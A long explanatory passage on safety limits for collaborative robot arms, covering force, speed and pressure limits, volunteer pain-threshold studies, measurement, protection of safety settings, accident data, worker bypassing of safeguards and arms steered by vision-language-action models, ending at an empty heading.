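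Power is force times speed, so a limit of 200 watts allows 267 newtons at 0.75 metres per second, but more than 1,300 newtons at 0.15 metres per second. A power limit therefore restrains a fast arm that pushes hard, but does little to protect a hand that a slow arm is pressing against the bench, so the force limit has to cover that case.

The force limit does not cap the initial peak. With the tool limit set to 120 newtons and no padding, the UR10e exceeded 280 newtons on the fixed device at 0.35 metres per second, in all three directions tested. The limit restricts how hard the motors push, but the moving arm also has kinetic energy that the hand must absorb.

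Universal Robots lists a tolerance of 25 newtons for its force limits. This is 18 percent of the 140 newtons permitted for a trapped hand and 38 percent of the 65 permitted for the face. If the tolerance works as the company's older manual defines it, an arm with a limit of 140 newtons can push with at most 115 in normal operation, so it could not press a plug into a socket that needs 130. If the force can overshoot the limit by 25 newtons, a trapped hand could be pressed with 165, and the integrator would have to enter 115 to stay within 140. An integrator who also uses 115 newtons in the speed formula must lower the speed limit for a trapped hand from 0.15 to 0.12 metres per second.

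### Lighter arms, padding and rounded tools

Designers can also let the arm move faster by making contact less harmful. A kilogram in the gripper lowers the permitted speed more than a kilogram in the arm, because the specification counts the whole load but only half the mass of the arm's moving parts. With a load of 8 kilograms instead of 2, the arm at the bench may move at only 0.50 metres per second near a free chest and 0.12 near a trapped hand. DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for this kind of collaboration.

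Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a software controller that makes an arm yield to an outside force as a lighter arm would. In simulation, this let two robots move faster within the specification's limits. On a real arm, the controller would have to respond within the few milliseconds before the force peaks. An integrator could rely on the lower apparent mass only if this response were a safety function.

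Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi instead limit the energy that the controller can give the arm. Their "energy tank" is a software quantity that decreases as the controller puts energy into the movement. When the tank is nearly empty, the controller must reduce its commands. If the tank starts with less energy than the body part can safely absorb, the arm can't build up more than that safe amount by itself. This method treats every contact as if the body part were trapped, because it assumes that the tissue absorbs all of the arm's energy. For the arm at the bench and a limit of 280 newtons, it limits the speed to 0.30 metres per second even when the hand is free. Zanella and colleagues warn that a tank that starts with far too much energy would never restrict the controller.

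Padding absorbs energy that would otherwise compress the tissue. Svarny and colleagues extended the specification's formula to include it. A pad that compresses by d and has a stiffness k_s stores up to ½k_s·d², which gives a speed limit for a trapped body part of

v = √[(F²/k + k_s·d²) / m_R]

Their pad compresses by 16 millimetres and has a stiffness of about 3 newtons per millimetre, so it absorbs 0.38 joules. A trapped hand at 140 newtons absorbs only 0.13 joules. On the arm at the bench, the pad would raise the limit for a trapped hand from 0.15 to 0.29 metres per second.

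In the tests without clamping, padding alone reduced the peak force by about 40 percent on the UR10e and 46 percent on the KUKA iiwa. When the device was fixed, padding reduced the peak force on the UR10e with its least restrictive preset by only 6 percent. The soft pad probably made the arm's own sensors detect the collision later, so the motors kept pushing for longer.

A pad that detects contact can trigger a stop before the rigid arm reaches the person. At 0.3 metres per second, the arm takes at least 53 milliseconds to compress 16 millimetres of padding. Compared with no pad, the peak force on the fixed device was 10 percent lower when the pad triggered the UR10e's protective stop and 56 percent lower when it triggered the emergency stop, although the arm reacted about equally fast in both cases. With the emergency stop, the arm could move at 0.45 metres per second and stay within the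 force limits at every test point. The specification's formula gives 0.13 metres per second for the lasting force on a trapped hand.

After the emergency stop, the arm stayed in place and kept pressing on the device, though with less than 140 newtons. In the other tests, it usually bounced back, which left no lasting force. This bounce has no safety rating, and DGUV does not allow integrators to rely on unrated functions when they measure contact forces. An integrator therefore cannot assume that speeds measured in tests where the arm bounced back are safe for a trapped hand.

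Rounded edges and elastic grippers spread the force over a larger area. DGUV recommends choosing paths that turn edges away from the operator and keep large movements away from the head. At the bench's speed limit of 250 millimetres per second, the arm would exceed the 140-newton limit on a trapped hand without the pad, but not with it. The pad only helps if it is between the arm and the hand, and it does not cover the gear housing in the gripper.

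## How the force and pressure limits were measured

The contact limits are meant to mark the onset of pain, which researchers can only find by pressing or striking volunteers until they report it. In the 2016 specification, only the pressure limits for slow pressing came from such tests. The force limits, such as the 140 newtons permitted on a trapped hand, and the allowance for impacts came from older literature. Researchers have since tested those on volunteers too, but Zanella and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 kept the 2016 values.

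### The Mainz study

Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, describe tests at the University Medical Center in Mainz on 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 worked in metalworking firms. A machine called an algometer pressed a square plunger of about 1.9 square centimetres, with rounded edges and corners, against 29 points on the body. The force rose by 5 newtons per second at most points, and by 2 at the jaw muscle, temple and neck. Participants pressed a button when the pressure just began to hurt, and the plunger withdrew. The researchers tested each point three times.

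Pain thresholds varied widely between participants. At the jaw muscle, half of them felt pain by 15 newtons, but the most sensitive tenth felt it by 9 and the least sensitive tenth only at 26 or more. At the pad of the forefinger on the non-dominant hand, the figures were 58, 35 and 102 newtons. Women's thresholds were about a quarter lower than men's, while age made little difference. Metalworkers tended to have higher thresholds, but at most of the body points tested, the difference could be due to chance.

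In 12,047 measurements, 10 people got 16 small bruises, all at the pelvis, thigh or calf. No point bruised after only one measurement, so repeated pressing probably contributed. Muttray and colleagues conclude that the pain threshold is a safe limit for healthy people at the points tested, but they do not extend this to people who are ill. They did not test the eyes or larynx because of the medical risk, or the feet because workers wear safety shoes.

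A thin film on the plunger measured how the pressure varied across its face. The film could not cover the corners, where the pressure tends to be highest, so the researchers estimated the missing values from neighbouring ones. They then rescaled all the values to add up to the measured force. The pressure limits in the specification are peak pressures calculated this way.

### What came from the literature

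According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the accident insurers' research institute (IFA) first searched publications and databases for injuries caused by external force. The search led to a German recommendation in 2009. As Muttray and colleagues quote it, the recommendation ruled out bleeding wounds, fractures and other lasting damage to the skeleton, a much laxer criterion than pain.

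RIA's *Testing Methods for Power & Force Limited Collaborative Applications* (2018) states that the specification's force values come from studies of minor injury. Zanella and colleagues credit the Mainz study with the force limits as well, but the study's results do not match them. On the back of the non-dominant hand, three quarters of the Mainz participants felt pain by 56 newtons and nobody's average threshold was above 119, but the specification permits 140. Part of the gap arises because the study used a small plunger, while the force limits are for blunt surfaces.

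There was even less evidence on impacts. *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) reports a review of more than 800 sources that found only a few usable impact studies on volunteers, and concludes that the literature did not contain enough data to set the limits. The specification's rule of doubling the slow-pressing limit for impacts is therefore an estimate.

### The Magdeburg tests

The Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation in Magdeburg set out to replace these estimates with measurements. In *Human-Robot Collaboration*, Behrens and Pliske (2019) report on its tests with 112 people between 2015 and 2019, which covered 28 of the specification's 29 body points. No participant took part in all the tests. For example, the blunt pressing tests involved 41 people for the trunk and limbs, but only 20 for the head.

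For slow pressing, the researchers used the same type of algometer as the Mainz team, but turned it by hand. For impacts, they built a pendulum that struck the participant at up to 1.25 metres per second. Its mass was set to about 16 or 6 kilograms, roughly the range of a collaborative arm's effective mass. After each painless impact, they raised the speed by 0.05 metres per second, or by 0.01 for the head, until the participant said "stop". The threshold had to lie between the last two impacts, so they took the midpoint.

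The researchers pressed and struck participants with an aluminium block like the Mainz plunger to find the pressure limits, and with a foam disc 30 millimetres across to find the force limits. Straps and vacuum cushions held the body part in place. Participants wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they could not anticipate an impact and tense their muscles.

The tests produced about 29,000 results and no injuries. At every point, people tolerated more force in an impact than in slow pressing, and more from the disc than from the block. Behrens and Pliske attribute the effect of contact area to how the spinal cord adds up pain signals. Either a few strong signals from under an edge or many weak ones from under a broad surface can cross the threshold for pain.

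### What a 75th-percentile limit means

The Magdeburg researchers then fitted a curve, a log-logistic distribution, to the results for each body point. It gives the force y by which a share q of people have felt pain, in a group where x is the share of men:

y = e^(β₀ + β₁x) · (q/(1 − q))^α

Here β₀ sets the general level, β₁ sets the difference between men and women, and α sets how much individuals differ. For slow pressing with the disc on the back of the hand, β₀ is 4.67, β₁ is zero and α is 0.28. With these values, half of people feel pain by 107 newtons and three quarters by 145 newtons.

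The researchers set their proposed limits at the 75th percentile (q = 0.75) because the specification's pressure limits use the same percentile. At a load equal to the limit, three out of four people already feel pain. For three out of four to feel no pain, q would have to be 0.25, which would lower the limit for the back of the hand from 145 newtons to 78.

RIA describes the specification's pressure values as "consistently within human pain tolerance limits". That can be true only if it means that people can bear the pain, not that they feel none.

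The proposed limits also assume that 70 percent of the workers are men. For slow pressing on the sternum (breastbone), the curve gives a limit of about 51 newtons for an all-female group and 97 for an all-male group. At the proposed limit of 80 newtons, about 93 percent of women would feel pain, compared with 61 percent of men. An integrator whose operators are mostly women would need a lower value to protect them equally well.

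The tests showed no significant difference between men and women at the fingers. They may have missed smaller differences, because reliably detecting one takes at least 41 people of each sex, and none of the groups had that many.

### The new forces and the factor of two

The table compares the specification's force limits with those the Magdeburg researchers proposed, in newtons.

| Body point | Pressing, specification | Pressing, proposed | Impact, specification | Impact, proposed |
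|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sternum | 140 | 80 | 280 | 110 |
| Back of the hand | 140 | 150 | 280 | 250 |
| Palm | 140 | 150 | 280 | 330 |
| Forefinger pad | 140 | 150 | 280 | 390 |
| Jaw muscle | 65 | 40 | No increase | 70 |

The older values hold up well for the hand, considering that they came from a literature search, but not for the chest. According to the fitted curves, 95 percent of people would feel pain at the 140 newtons permitted for pressing on the sternum, and nearly everyone would at the 280 newtons permitted for an impact. Even the 50 newtons that a weak Class I robot can exert would hurt about 80 percent of people at the jaw muscle.

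The foam disc covers only about 7 square centimetres, and a robot's forearm could spread its force over a larger area of the chest. The disc is also softer than most robot surfaces. The researchers had no guidance on what a typical blunt contact looks like, and they left open how well the disc represents one.

The doubling rule sets the impact limit at twice the pressing limit. For blunt contact, the measured ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 and averaged about 1.8. It reached two at only five of the 24 points (with the left and right hands combined), and four of those five were on the palm side of the hand or the forefinger. Doubling suits these five points but permits too much force at nearly all the others. At the sternum, for example, doubling the measured pressing limit would give 160 newtons, while the measured impact limit is 110.

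### The disputed pressures

The pressure limits come from the larger Mainz study, but the evidence against some of them is stronger. The Magdeburg researchers repeated the Mainz pressing test on a control group of 11 people to check that the two studies' methods were comparable. The table gives the 75th percentiles in newtons per square centimetre. The hand values are for the non-dominant hand.

| Body point | Specification (Mainz) | Magdeburg control group |
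|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 |
| Back of the hand | 190 | 180 |
| Shin | 220 | 210 |
| Palm | 260 | 70 |
| Thigh | 250 | 80 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 40 |

The studies' pressure values agree where bone lies just under the skin but differ by a factor of three or more over soft tissue. The forces at which people felt pain differed much less, so the disagreement probably comes from how the teams calculated peak pressures, especially at the corners that the film did not cover, where both teams had to estimate them. The Magdeburg researchers began a computer simulation to check their estimates but ran out of money for it.

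The Mainz value for the abdomen, 140 newtons per square centimetre, also seems too high based on a rough calculation. Three quarters of the Mainz participants felt pain there by 36 newtons, which averages 19 newtons per square centimetre over the plunger. Pressure is normally somewhat higher at the edges, so the true value should be above 19, but a peak of 140 would be seven times the average, and soft tissue tends to even out the pressure.

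Other volunteer studies had similar results. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, used the same kind of plunger on men in South Korea and measured pressures much closer to the Magdeburg results. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* gives 75th percentiles of 61, 48 and 23 for the first three body points, which are the forehead, temple and jaw muscle in the specification's numbering. The specification permits 130, 110 and 110 at those points. Behrens and Pliske do not believe the Mainz pressures represent people's actual pain thresholds, and they recommend that future standards use the values from their control group. Eleven people is a small sample for setting a worldwide limit, but the Mainz values for soft tissue now look too high.

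Integrators can also misuse the pressure limits by comparing them with an average pressure. Zanella and colleagues multiply a pressure limit by the contact area to get a permitted force, which assumes that the pressure is the same everywhere under the tool. For the Mainz plunger on the back of the hand, this calculation permits about 360 newtons (190 N/cm² × 1.9 cm²), but three quarters of the participants felt pain at 56 newtons or less. The separate force limit of 140 newtons would rule out a force as high as 360, but every participant in the study would still have felt pain at 140.

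### Sharp edges, the head and the neck

Even the harder of the two test objects had edges rounded to a radius of 2 millimetres. None of these tests involved screw tips or sheet-metal edges, which can cut the skin at forces that would not hurt if applied by a blunt surface. The specification does not allow sharp contacts, so an integrator cannot justify one by showing that its calculated pressure is below the limit. The Magdeburg researchers classify a contact area of 0.5 square centimetres as sharp.

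Behrens and Elkmann state that the specification does not permit impacts to the head or neck. But the Magdeburg tests produced impact values for the head, from 70 newtons at the jaw muscle to 150 at the forehead. These values could support a limit for accidental contact, but they do not cover the eyes.

The physicians in Magdeburg ruled out any test on the neck muscle because nerve tracts that control vital functions run close to it, and a blow could make a participant faint and fall. So the researchers estimated the neck's limits from other points on the body. In 2019 they scaled up the values for the jaw muscle and got 80 newtons for an impact. Later they used the temple instead and got 110. Changing the reference point raised the result by more than a third, so neither figure is a good basis for letting a robot strike someone's neck.

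### Pain or injury as the threshold

The Magdeburg researchers themselves question whether pain is the right criterion. Early studies suggest that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force that first causes pain. The speed formula makes permitted speed proportional to permitted force, so a limit based on injury could let the arm at the assembly bench approach a trapped hand at about 0.45 metres per second instead of 0.15. Pain is also a less objective measure than a bruise because it depends on a person's emotional state.

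Pain is the mildest measurable effect beyond discomfort. A limit based on it leaves a margin for people who bruise easily and for errors in the integrator's calculation. Researchers can also measure pain thresholds in volunteers without injuring them, which is why there are data for almost the whole body.

Much less evidence supports the factor of three. In the institute's pilot study of injuries, the largest group had 14 people, and the researchers struck only the arm and the back of the hand, waiting more than a week between impacts on the same person. Behrens and Elkmann report that visual examination missed injuries and that magnetic resonance imaging was more reliable. If so, injury may begin at lower forces than the visible bruises suggest. Their presentation states that the thresholds for pain exceed those for injury, but the researchers later reported the reverse. The statement may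 be a wording error, but DGUV's *Pain threshold map of the human body* also places the pain threshold close to the onset of injury, and some of the Mainz participants bruised at loads they had only just found painful.

DGUV bases the permitted load on either the onset of pain or the onset of injury (swelling or a minor bruise), depending on the collision risk in the application. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a worker who is bumped twenty times a shift needs more protection from pain than one who might be bumped once a year. However, this approach would need better injury data, especially for the trunk and head.

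A measure that works for any shape of tool could also replace force and pressure. Two impacts in the pilot study had almost the same mass and speed. One reached 928 newtons with a peak pressure of 80 newtons per square centimetre, and the participant rated the pain at 3. The other reached only 292 newtons but had a peak pressure of 366 newtons per square centimetre, and the pain was rated at 4. Behrens and Elkmann found that power density, the energy transferred per unit of area and time, was the only quantity whose threshold did not seem to depend on the object's shape.

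### Measuring a contact on site

The specification gives limits but does not explain how to measure the force and pressure of a contact. RIA published a test method for this in 2018, which covers new installations and later changes such as repairs. ISO published its own, ISO/PAS 5672, in 2023, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 has an informative annex on these measurements.

The integrator fixes a measuring device where the arm could hit or trap someone and runs the task program into it. The device contains a force cell and a spring about as stiff as the body part being tested. Padding on top imitates the skin and soft tissue, and the integrator can place a pressure film over it. The integrator then compares the peak force, the lasting force and the peak pressure with the limits for that body part.

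The choice of spring greatly affects the result. If the arm at the bench, with its effective mass of 12 kilograms, strikes the fixed device at 0.30 metres per second, the collision model predicts a peak of 285 newtons with the hand spring (75 newtons per millimetre) and 164 newtons with the chest spring (25 newtons per millimetre). An integrator who tested for a trapped hand with the chest spring would approve a contact that exceeds the limit of 280 newtons.

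The sensors must also be fast, because the force on a trapped hand peaks about 20 milliseconds after contact. A sensor that takes 100 readings per second would record only one or two before the peak. In their impact tests, the Magdeburg researchers recorded the force 10,000 times per second and the pressure about 2,000 times per second.

Force measurements are much more reliable than pressure measurements. The force cells in the Mainz and Magdeburg studies had errors of about 2 percent, or 3 newtons at a limit of 140 newtons. The Magdeburg pressure film had an error of up to 10 percent even where it covered the surface, and estimates for uncovered corners can add far more error, as the dispute over the Mainz values shows. If a part comes close to the pressure limit, rounding its edges is safer than relying on the film.

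To make the devices behave more like a human body, IFA and the Fraunhofer institute used the pendulum data to work out how force rises as tissue deforms. They express this as a band, called a biomechanical corridor, that covers the variation between people. IFA has built a measuring device with human-like mechanical properties, the KDMG-KOLROBOT.

### The next revision

Zanella and colleagues expect a future revision of the limits to keep the number ISO/TS 15066. DGUV says it has submitted the Magdeburg results to the standards committees and that the next revision will take them into account.

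If the committees adopt the proposed force limits, robots will have to move more slowly near the chest but may move slightly faster near the palm. For the arm at the bench, the permitted speed would fall from 0.58 to 0.23 metres per second for an impact on a free chest and rise from 1.35 to 1.59 for an impact on a free palm. The proposed pressure limits could matter more in practice, because many tools and workpieces have edges. The limit for pressing on the palm would fall from 260 to about 70 newtons per square centimetre, so some applications that meet today's limits would need rounder grippers or lower forces.

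## How the limits are set, checked, protected and defeated

A contact limit protects people only after an integrator has entered it in the safety controller and shown that it works on the real arm. After that, someone has to make sure the limit changes only after a new assessment, because the controller enforces whatever value it holds.

### From the risk assessment to a number

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 relies on ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, for its risk assessment method. Before looking for hazards, the integrator defines what the installation is for, who will use it and where, and what misuse is reasonably foreseeable. If the estimated risk is too high, the integrator reduces it and assesses the installation again.

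To reduce a risk, the integrator first tries to change the design, then adds safeguards, and relies on warnings and instructions only for the risk that remains. Hartmann and colleagues report that Part 2 now lists 22 kinds of task to consider, up from 10. The additions include commissioning, software integration and disposal, during which people often work close to an arm without its usual safeguards.

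A worker at the assembly bench might grab for a falling gear housing, which DGUV lists as a foreseeable situation, along with leaning in to watch the work and reaching in to clear a fault. The gripper could trap the worker's hand against the bench, where the lasting force may not exceed 140 newtons. For a padded gripper, the collision formula from the section on force limiting gives a maximum speed of about 290 millimetres per second, and the integrator chooses 250.

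Epson's *Robot Controller Safety Function Manual* (2025) shows how such a number reaches the safety controller. The integrator opens a separate program, types in the new value and enters a password. The software sends the value to the safety controller and displays what it returns, so the integrator can spot a transmission error before applying the change. The robot controller then restarts, and the integrator reopens the program to check that the new value is there.

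A drawback of separating the safety settings from the task program is that some facts about the robot are stored twice. On Epson controllers, the tool position in the safety settings is not linked to the one in the programming software. If a technician fits a longer gripper and updates only the programming software, the arm works accurately, but its speed limit still applies to the old point.

### The test on site and the record

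Epson gives a test for a speed limit of 1,000 millimetres per second. A program first moves the arm at 500, which should cause no reaction. The tester then raises the speed to 1,500 and checks that the arm makes an emergency stop. Running only the normal task program would prove little, because an arm that stays below its limit behaves the same whether the limit is on or off. Epson recommends starting at low speed and gradually increasing it to check the stopping distance, which its simulator cannot predict accurately.

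For the trapped hand, the integrator also has to measure the contact. If the device shows a lasting force of 155 newtons at the bench, DGUV's usual remedy is to lower the force and speed limits and measure again. If the pressure is still too high, the integrator has to change the design.

The integrator then signs a declaration of conformity for the whole installation and keeps the risk assessment on file. The customer receives the declaration, the operating instructions and the force and pressure limits for each expected contact. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition also requires the handbook to state the effective masses and contact areas used for force limiting, and the stopping distances used for speed and separation monitoring. With these figures, a later inspector can check the calculation as well as the result.

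German workplace law requires regular inspections, and DGUV advises doing them every year. The contact forces may need measuring again after a crash, a repair, a change of parts or a new task program. Worn joints and brakes can also change these forces, even if nobody has touched the settings.

### Passwords, checksums and who can change a limit

According to Universal Robots' *Safety Configuration*, anyone at the arm's teach pendant can view the limits, but editing them requires the safety password. Both Universal Robots and Epson print the default password in their documentation, so it offers no real protection until someone replaces it. Epson's software prompts for a new one when it first starts. Epson allows only a "safety manager" to change the password and says that person should check all new settings before anyone applies them. If several people share the password, though, it can't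 be used to tell which of them made a change.

A checksum helps to detect changes to the safety parameters. The software calculates this short value from all the parameters together, so changing a speed limit from 250 to 2,500 will almost certainly change the checksum. An inspector who has the checksum from the acceptance test can compare one value instead of going through every setting. Epson's sample program for exporting the safety parameters lists 181 of them. Epson also includes the time of the last change in the calculation, so if someone raises a limit for one shift and then restores it, the checksum should still differ from the recorded one.

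The 2025 edition requires checksums for safety parameters and protection against unauthorised changes to them. A checksum is useful only if someone compares it with the record, and it cannot show whether new settings are dangerous or whether a value was already wrong at acceptance. For example, Epson lets the integrator set a joint's permitted range to the robot's maximum, and warns that this "virtually eliminates" the limit.

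Limits can also disappear during maintenance. After a firmware update, the robot data in an Epson controller may no longer match the data in its safety controller. A repair function copies the data across, but it also resets the safety functions to their factory settings. The integrator must then re-enter and test the limits. A technician who skips this step could put the arm back into service without the limits that the risk assessment relies on.

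As on ABB robots, the task program on Epson controllers can read safety data but cannot change the safety limits. It can set a maximum speed for its planning, but the test at 1,500 millimetres per second shows that this does not raise the safety limit.

A task program can, however, affect which approved set of limits applies. On a Universal Robots arm, it can switch between the normal and reduced settings by moving the tool through a trigger plane. This is acceptable because the integrator has approved both sets and the safety controller itself monitors the tool's position. Letting an ordinary program output control the safety input that selects the reduced settings would be a mistake, because a programming error could then restore the normal speed while a worker stood next to the arm.

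Epson wires such inputs on the same principle as ABB, so a speed limit is off only while its input receives a signal.

### Modes, enabling switch and restart

The operating mode also determines which protection is active. On Epson controllers, the signal from a gate switch or scanner stops the arm only in automatic mode. In manual mode, a technician can stand inside the open cell and move the arm, so a different protection has to stop it if it moves unexpectedly.

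That is the purpose of the three-position enabling switch on the teach pendant, which works like the one for hand guidance. On an Epson robot, letting go of the switch or clenching it triggers a controlled stop, after which the safety controller cuts the motor power. The switch gives less protection to a second person in the cell, who depends on the technician to notice the danger.

According to Universal Robots, this switch was optional for force-limited robots under the 2011 edition and is mandatory under the 2025 edition. In 2017, DGUV accepted that strict limits could replace the switch if they made programming and repair as safe as the switch did. But it noted that users can normally change the limits, so most robots would still need the switch.

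The 2025 edition also prohibits the common practice of mixing manual and automatic operation. The robot must be in one mode or the other, and a safety function controls the switch between them.

A technician holding the pendant also needs to know that nobody else can start the arm. The new edition therefore requires a single point of control, meaning only one source can command motion at a time. If a production computer sends a start command while the technician is in the cell, the arm must not respond. On Universal Robots arms, external software needs explicit permission to take control, and the person with the pendant can always take it back. For wireless pendants, Part 2 requires pairing with the robot, detection of a lost signal and a clear indication of which robot the pendant controls. Otherwise, a technician in a row of identical cells could move the wrong arm.

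A restart interlock keeps the robot stopped after a safety stop until someone deliberately resets it, which should happen from a place with a full view of the cell. Suppose a worker walks through a light curtain and stands between it and the robot. The arm stops when the worker interrupts the beams, but the beams are clear again once the worker has passed, so without an interlock the arm could start moving with the worker inside. If a scanner covers the whole area where a person could stand, an automatic restart can be acceptable, because the scanner still detects the worker.

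### Attacks on the safety settings

All these controls apply to people using the robot's own interfaces, but an attacker might be able to alter the settings over the factory network. The 2011 edition had no requirements on this. The 2025 edition requires both the robot manufacturer and the integrator to assess cyber threats. If they find that an attack could create a safety risk, they must take measures against it, including preventing unauthorised access to hardware, software and configuration data. Depending on the threat, this can mean user authentication or encrypted communication. The integrator's handbook must describe the protection, such as firewalls and recovery plans, and how the user should maintain it, for example by installing updates.

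The requirement depends heavily on the quality of the assessment, because a manufacturer that overlooks a threat will not protect against it. The robot standard refers to other documents for detailed guidance, mainly the IEC 62443 series on industrial cybersecurity. Universal Robots received a certificate under that series in December 2025, but only for its development process. The company plans to have the security of its PolyScope X software certified by 2027.

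Attackers can reach a safety controller even when it is separate from the ordinary control system. In 2017, attackers used malware known as Triton to get into the independent safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Like a robot's safety controller, these devices were meant to shut down the process if it became dangerous, whatever the ordinary control system did. Some of them went into their safe state and shut the plant down, which led to the discovery of the attack.

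The reliability ratings cover random faults, not attacks. If an attacker changes a speed limit that both channels use, the channels still match, so comparing them does not reveal the change. The settings therefore need access control as well as redundancy.

### Deaths during maintenance

For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the US census of fatal work injuries for terms such as "robot" and "laser guided" and then read each description. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 34 cases the robot was fixed in place, and in 32 a robot moving under its own power made contact with the victim. Most cases appeared to involve traditional industrial robots.

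At least 24 of the 41 people died while someone was maintaining the robot. The descriptions include the type of work in 17 of these cases, and 12 of those involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding a fault. These are short interruptions that may happen several times a shift. Maintenance appears in 73 percent of all cases from 2005 onwards, up from 42 percent before that. But the census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011, so part of the increase may come from better records.

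US investigators have examined some robot deaths in detail, and Layne summarises four of them:

- A worker entered the cell of a die-casting machine without shutting it down, and the robot arm struck him.
- Someone unintentionally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck the victim.
- A worker had climbed onto a robot to look for tools when the moulding machine started its next cycle.
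- A worker was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it started again and crushed him.

Nobody had properly switched off and locked out the machine in any of the four cases. In a lockout, a worker disconnects the energy supply and secures the switch with a personal padlock so nobody else can turn it on. A lower speed limit might have made some of these accidents less severe, but a fenced robot usually runs fast because nobody is supposed to be inside the fence. The main protection for someone who enters is a lockout, or manual mode with an enabling switch.

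### Injuries and collaborative applications

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identifies 77 accidents between 2015 and 2022, with severe but mostly non-fatal injuries, from reports that US employers must file after events such as amputations. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of these accidents, which caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots were involved in the other 23, which mostly caused fractures of the legs and feet.

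The largest set of cases comes from insurance claims. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) started with 2,399 claims that matched their search terms. Three reviewers read each description and kept 1,076 claims. In 85 percent of these, the worker missed no more than seven days of work. Six workers were permanently unable to return to any job, and their claims made up almost half of the $8.3 million total cost.

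The study classifies 76 percent of the claims as collaborative, but this category is much broader than a collaborative application under ISO 10218, so the figure does not show that robots sharing space with people cause most injuries. The reviewers counted tasks such as welding and material handling as collaborative. They worked from descriptions of one to three sentences, and for 55 percent of the claims they could not tell whether the robot was in a cage. The claims also begin in 2001, seven years before Universal Robots says it pioneered human–robot collaboration. Many of the workers in the collaborative category were probably loading or tending conventional robots.

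Many of the injuries also had little to do with a moving robot arm. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting parts, and a tenth from falls and slips. In 165 claims, the worker struck an object that may have been stationary. In 445 claims (41 percent), objects or equipment struck or trapped the worker, and some of those objects were probably not robots. The limits described earlier could therefore have prevented only a minority of the injuries.

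Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by about half over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the safety standards may have contributed. This is plausible, but they do not compare the claims with the number of robots or workers, so fewer people in factories could also explain part of the fall.

DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015) shows about 2,200 accidents in Germany from 2005 to 2012 that kept someone off work for more than three days, of which 59 led to accident benefits or death. The number of accidents per year fell while the number of installed robots rose from 126,000 to about 162,000. The accident figures include some other automatic handling machines, so they overstate the risk from robots alone.

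None of these figures shows how often a speed, force or position limit was absent, wrongly set or bypassed. The US death census and the Ohio claims do not record the safety settings, and Suresh and colleagues note that earlier US studies did not examine operating conditions in detail. The figures also do not separate force-limited robots from others, so a low number of recorded injuries from force-limited robots would be weak evidence that the contact limits are right. To find out, investigators would have to record the operating mode, the active limits and the checksum after each accident.

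### Why people defeat safeguards

The evidence that people bypass safeguards is better for machines in general. In a survey published in 2006, the German accident insurers estimated that people bypassed about 37 percent of protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or occasionally. DGUV's 2015 guide also lists bypassing as a cause of robot accidents but gives no figure.

People usually defeat a safeguard because it gets in the way of their work. Suppose a cell jams ten times in an eight-hour shift. Clearing a jam takes one minute if the worker reaches in past a disabled gate switch, and six minutes with a proper shutdown and restart. Following the rules takes an extra 50 minutes, about a tenth of the shift. A worker who has to meet a production target has a strong incentive to disable the switch, and a supervisor has a reason to overlook it.

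Critics of strict limits argue that they make bypassing more likely. A robot that is too slow or stops too often loses money, so someone will eventually raise the limit or disable the scanner. The installation may then be less safe than one with a more generous limit that people respect. The critics are right about the incentive, and many of the German integrators surveyed in 2025 said that safety standards restrict performance. But people would still want to save the five minutes at each jam if the limit were higher, and they would be exposed to more force even when nobody was bypassing anything.

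ISO 14119, the standard on gate switches and similar interlocks, calls for designers to consider why someone would want to bypass a device and to reduce that motive. A new annex in ISO 10218 Part 2 covers stations where people load and unload parts by hand, and includes guidance on preventing bypassing. For example, if a parts rack often jams, the integrator could redesign it to jam less often or let workers clear jams from outside the fence.

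A technician may need to work inside the guarded area, for example to watch a weld up close and find out why it fails. If the robot offers no permitted way to do this, the technician may disable the gate switch. DGUV's 2015 guide therefore describes special operating modes for observing a process. The high-speed manual mode in the 2025 edition serves a similar purpose for testing programs. It requires an enabling switch and may not be used for production.

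How an arm responds to an exceeded limit also affects people's incentive to change it. When an Epson arm exceeds its speed limit, it stops, and someone has to fix the cause and reset the controller. If this happens several times a day, raising the limit is an easy way to prevent the stops. Arms that slow down in time to avoid a stop, such as those from Universal Robots, give people less reason to change the limit.

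A worker can disable some gate switches with tape or a spare key, and a supervisor walking past may notice. Raising a speed limit in software requires the safety password, but the robot looks the same afterwards. The most reliable sign is then the changed checksum, which someone has to check regularly.

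## Robots steered by learned models

Some robot arms now use a neural network instead of a hand-written task program. The network, called a vision-language-action (VLA) model, receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the sponge into the basket", and outputs the arm's next small movements, often in short batches. It learns mainly by imitation. People steer an arm through a task dozens or hundreds of times, and training adjusts the network until it produces similar movements from similar images.

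The safety controller works the same way with a VLA model as with a written program. At the assembly bench, it still stops the arm if the model commands 800 millimetres per second where the limit is 250. It uses no information about what produced the command, so the limits hold even if the model isn't certified. Enforcing limits separately from the model eases, but does not remove, the tension between flexible models and deterministic safety certification, which *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, lists among the core barriers to using VLA models in industry.

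Using a learned model changes the integrator's work more than it changes the safety controller. The integrator can inspect the paths in a written program, but a model's path depends on what the cameras show and can differ on every run. The integrator therefore has to assume that the arm may go anywhere in its restricted space, with any edge of the gripper in front. If that space includes the worker's face, the collision formula limits the arm to about 130 millimetres per second at the bench. A model may also pick up something heavier than the gear housings that a written program always lifts, and a heavier load lowers the speed that is safe in a collision.

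### The arm with the knife

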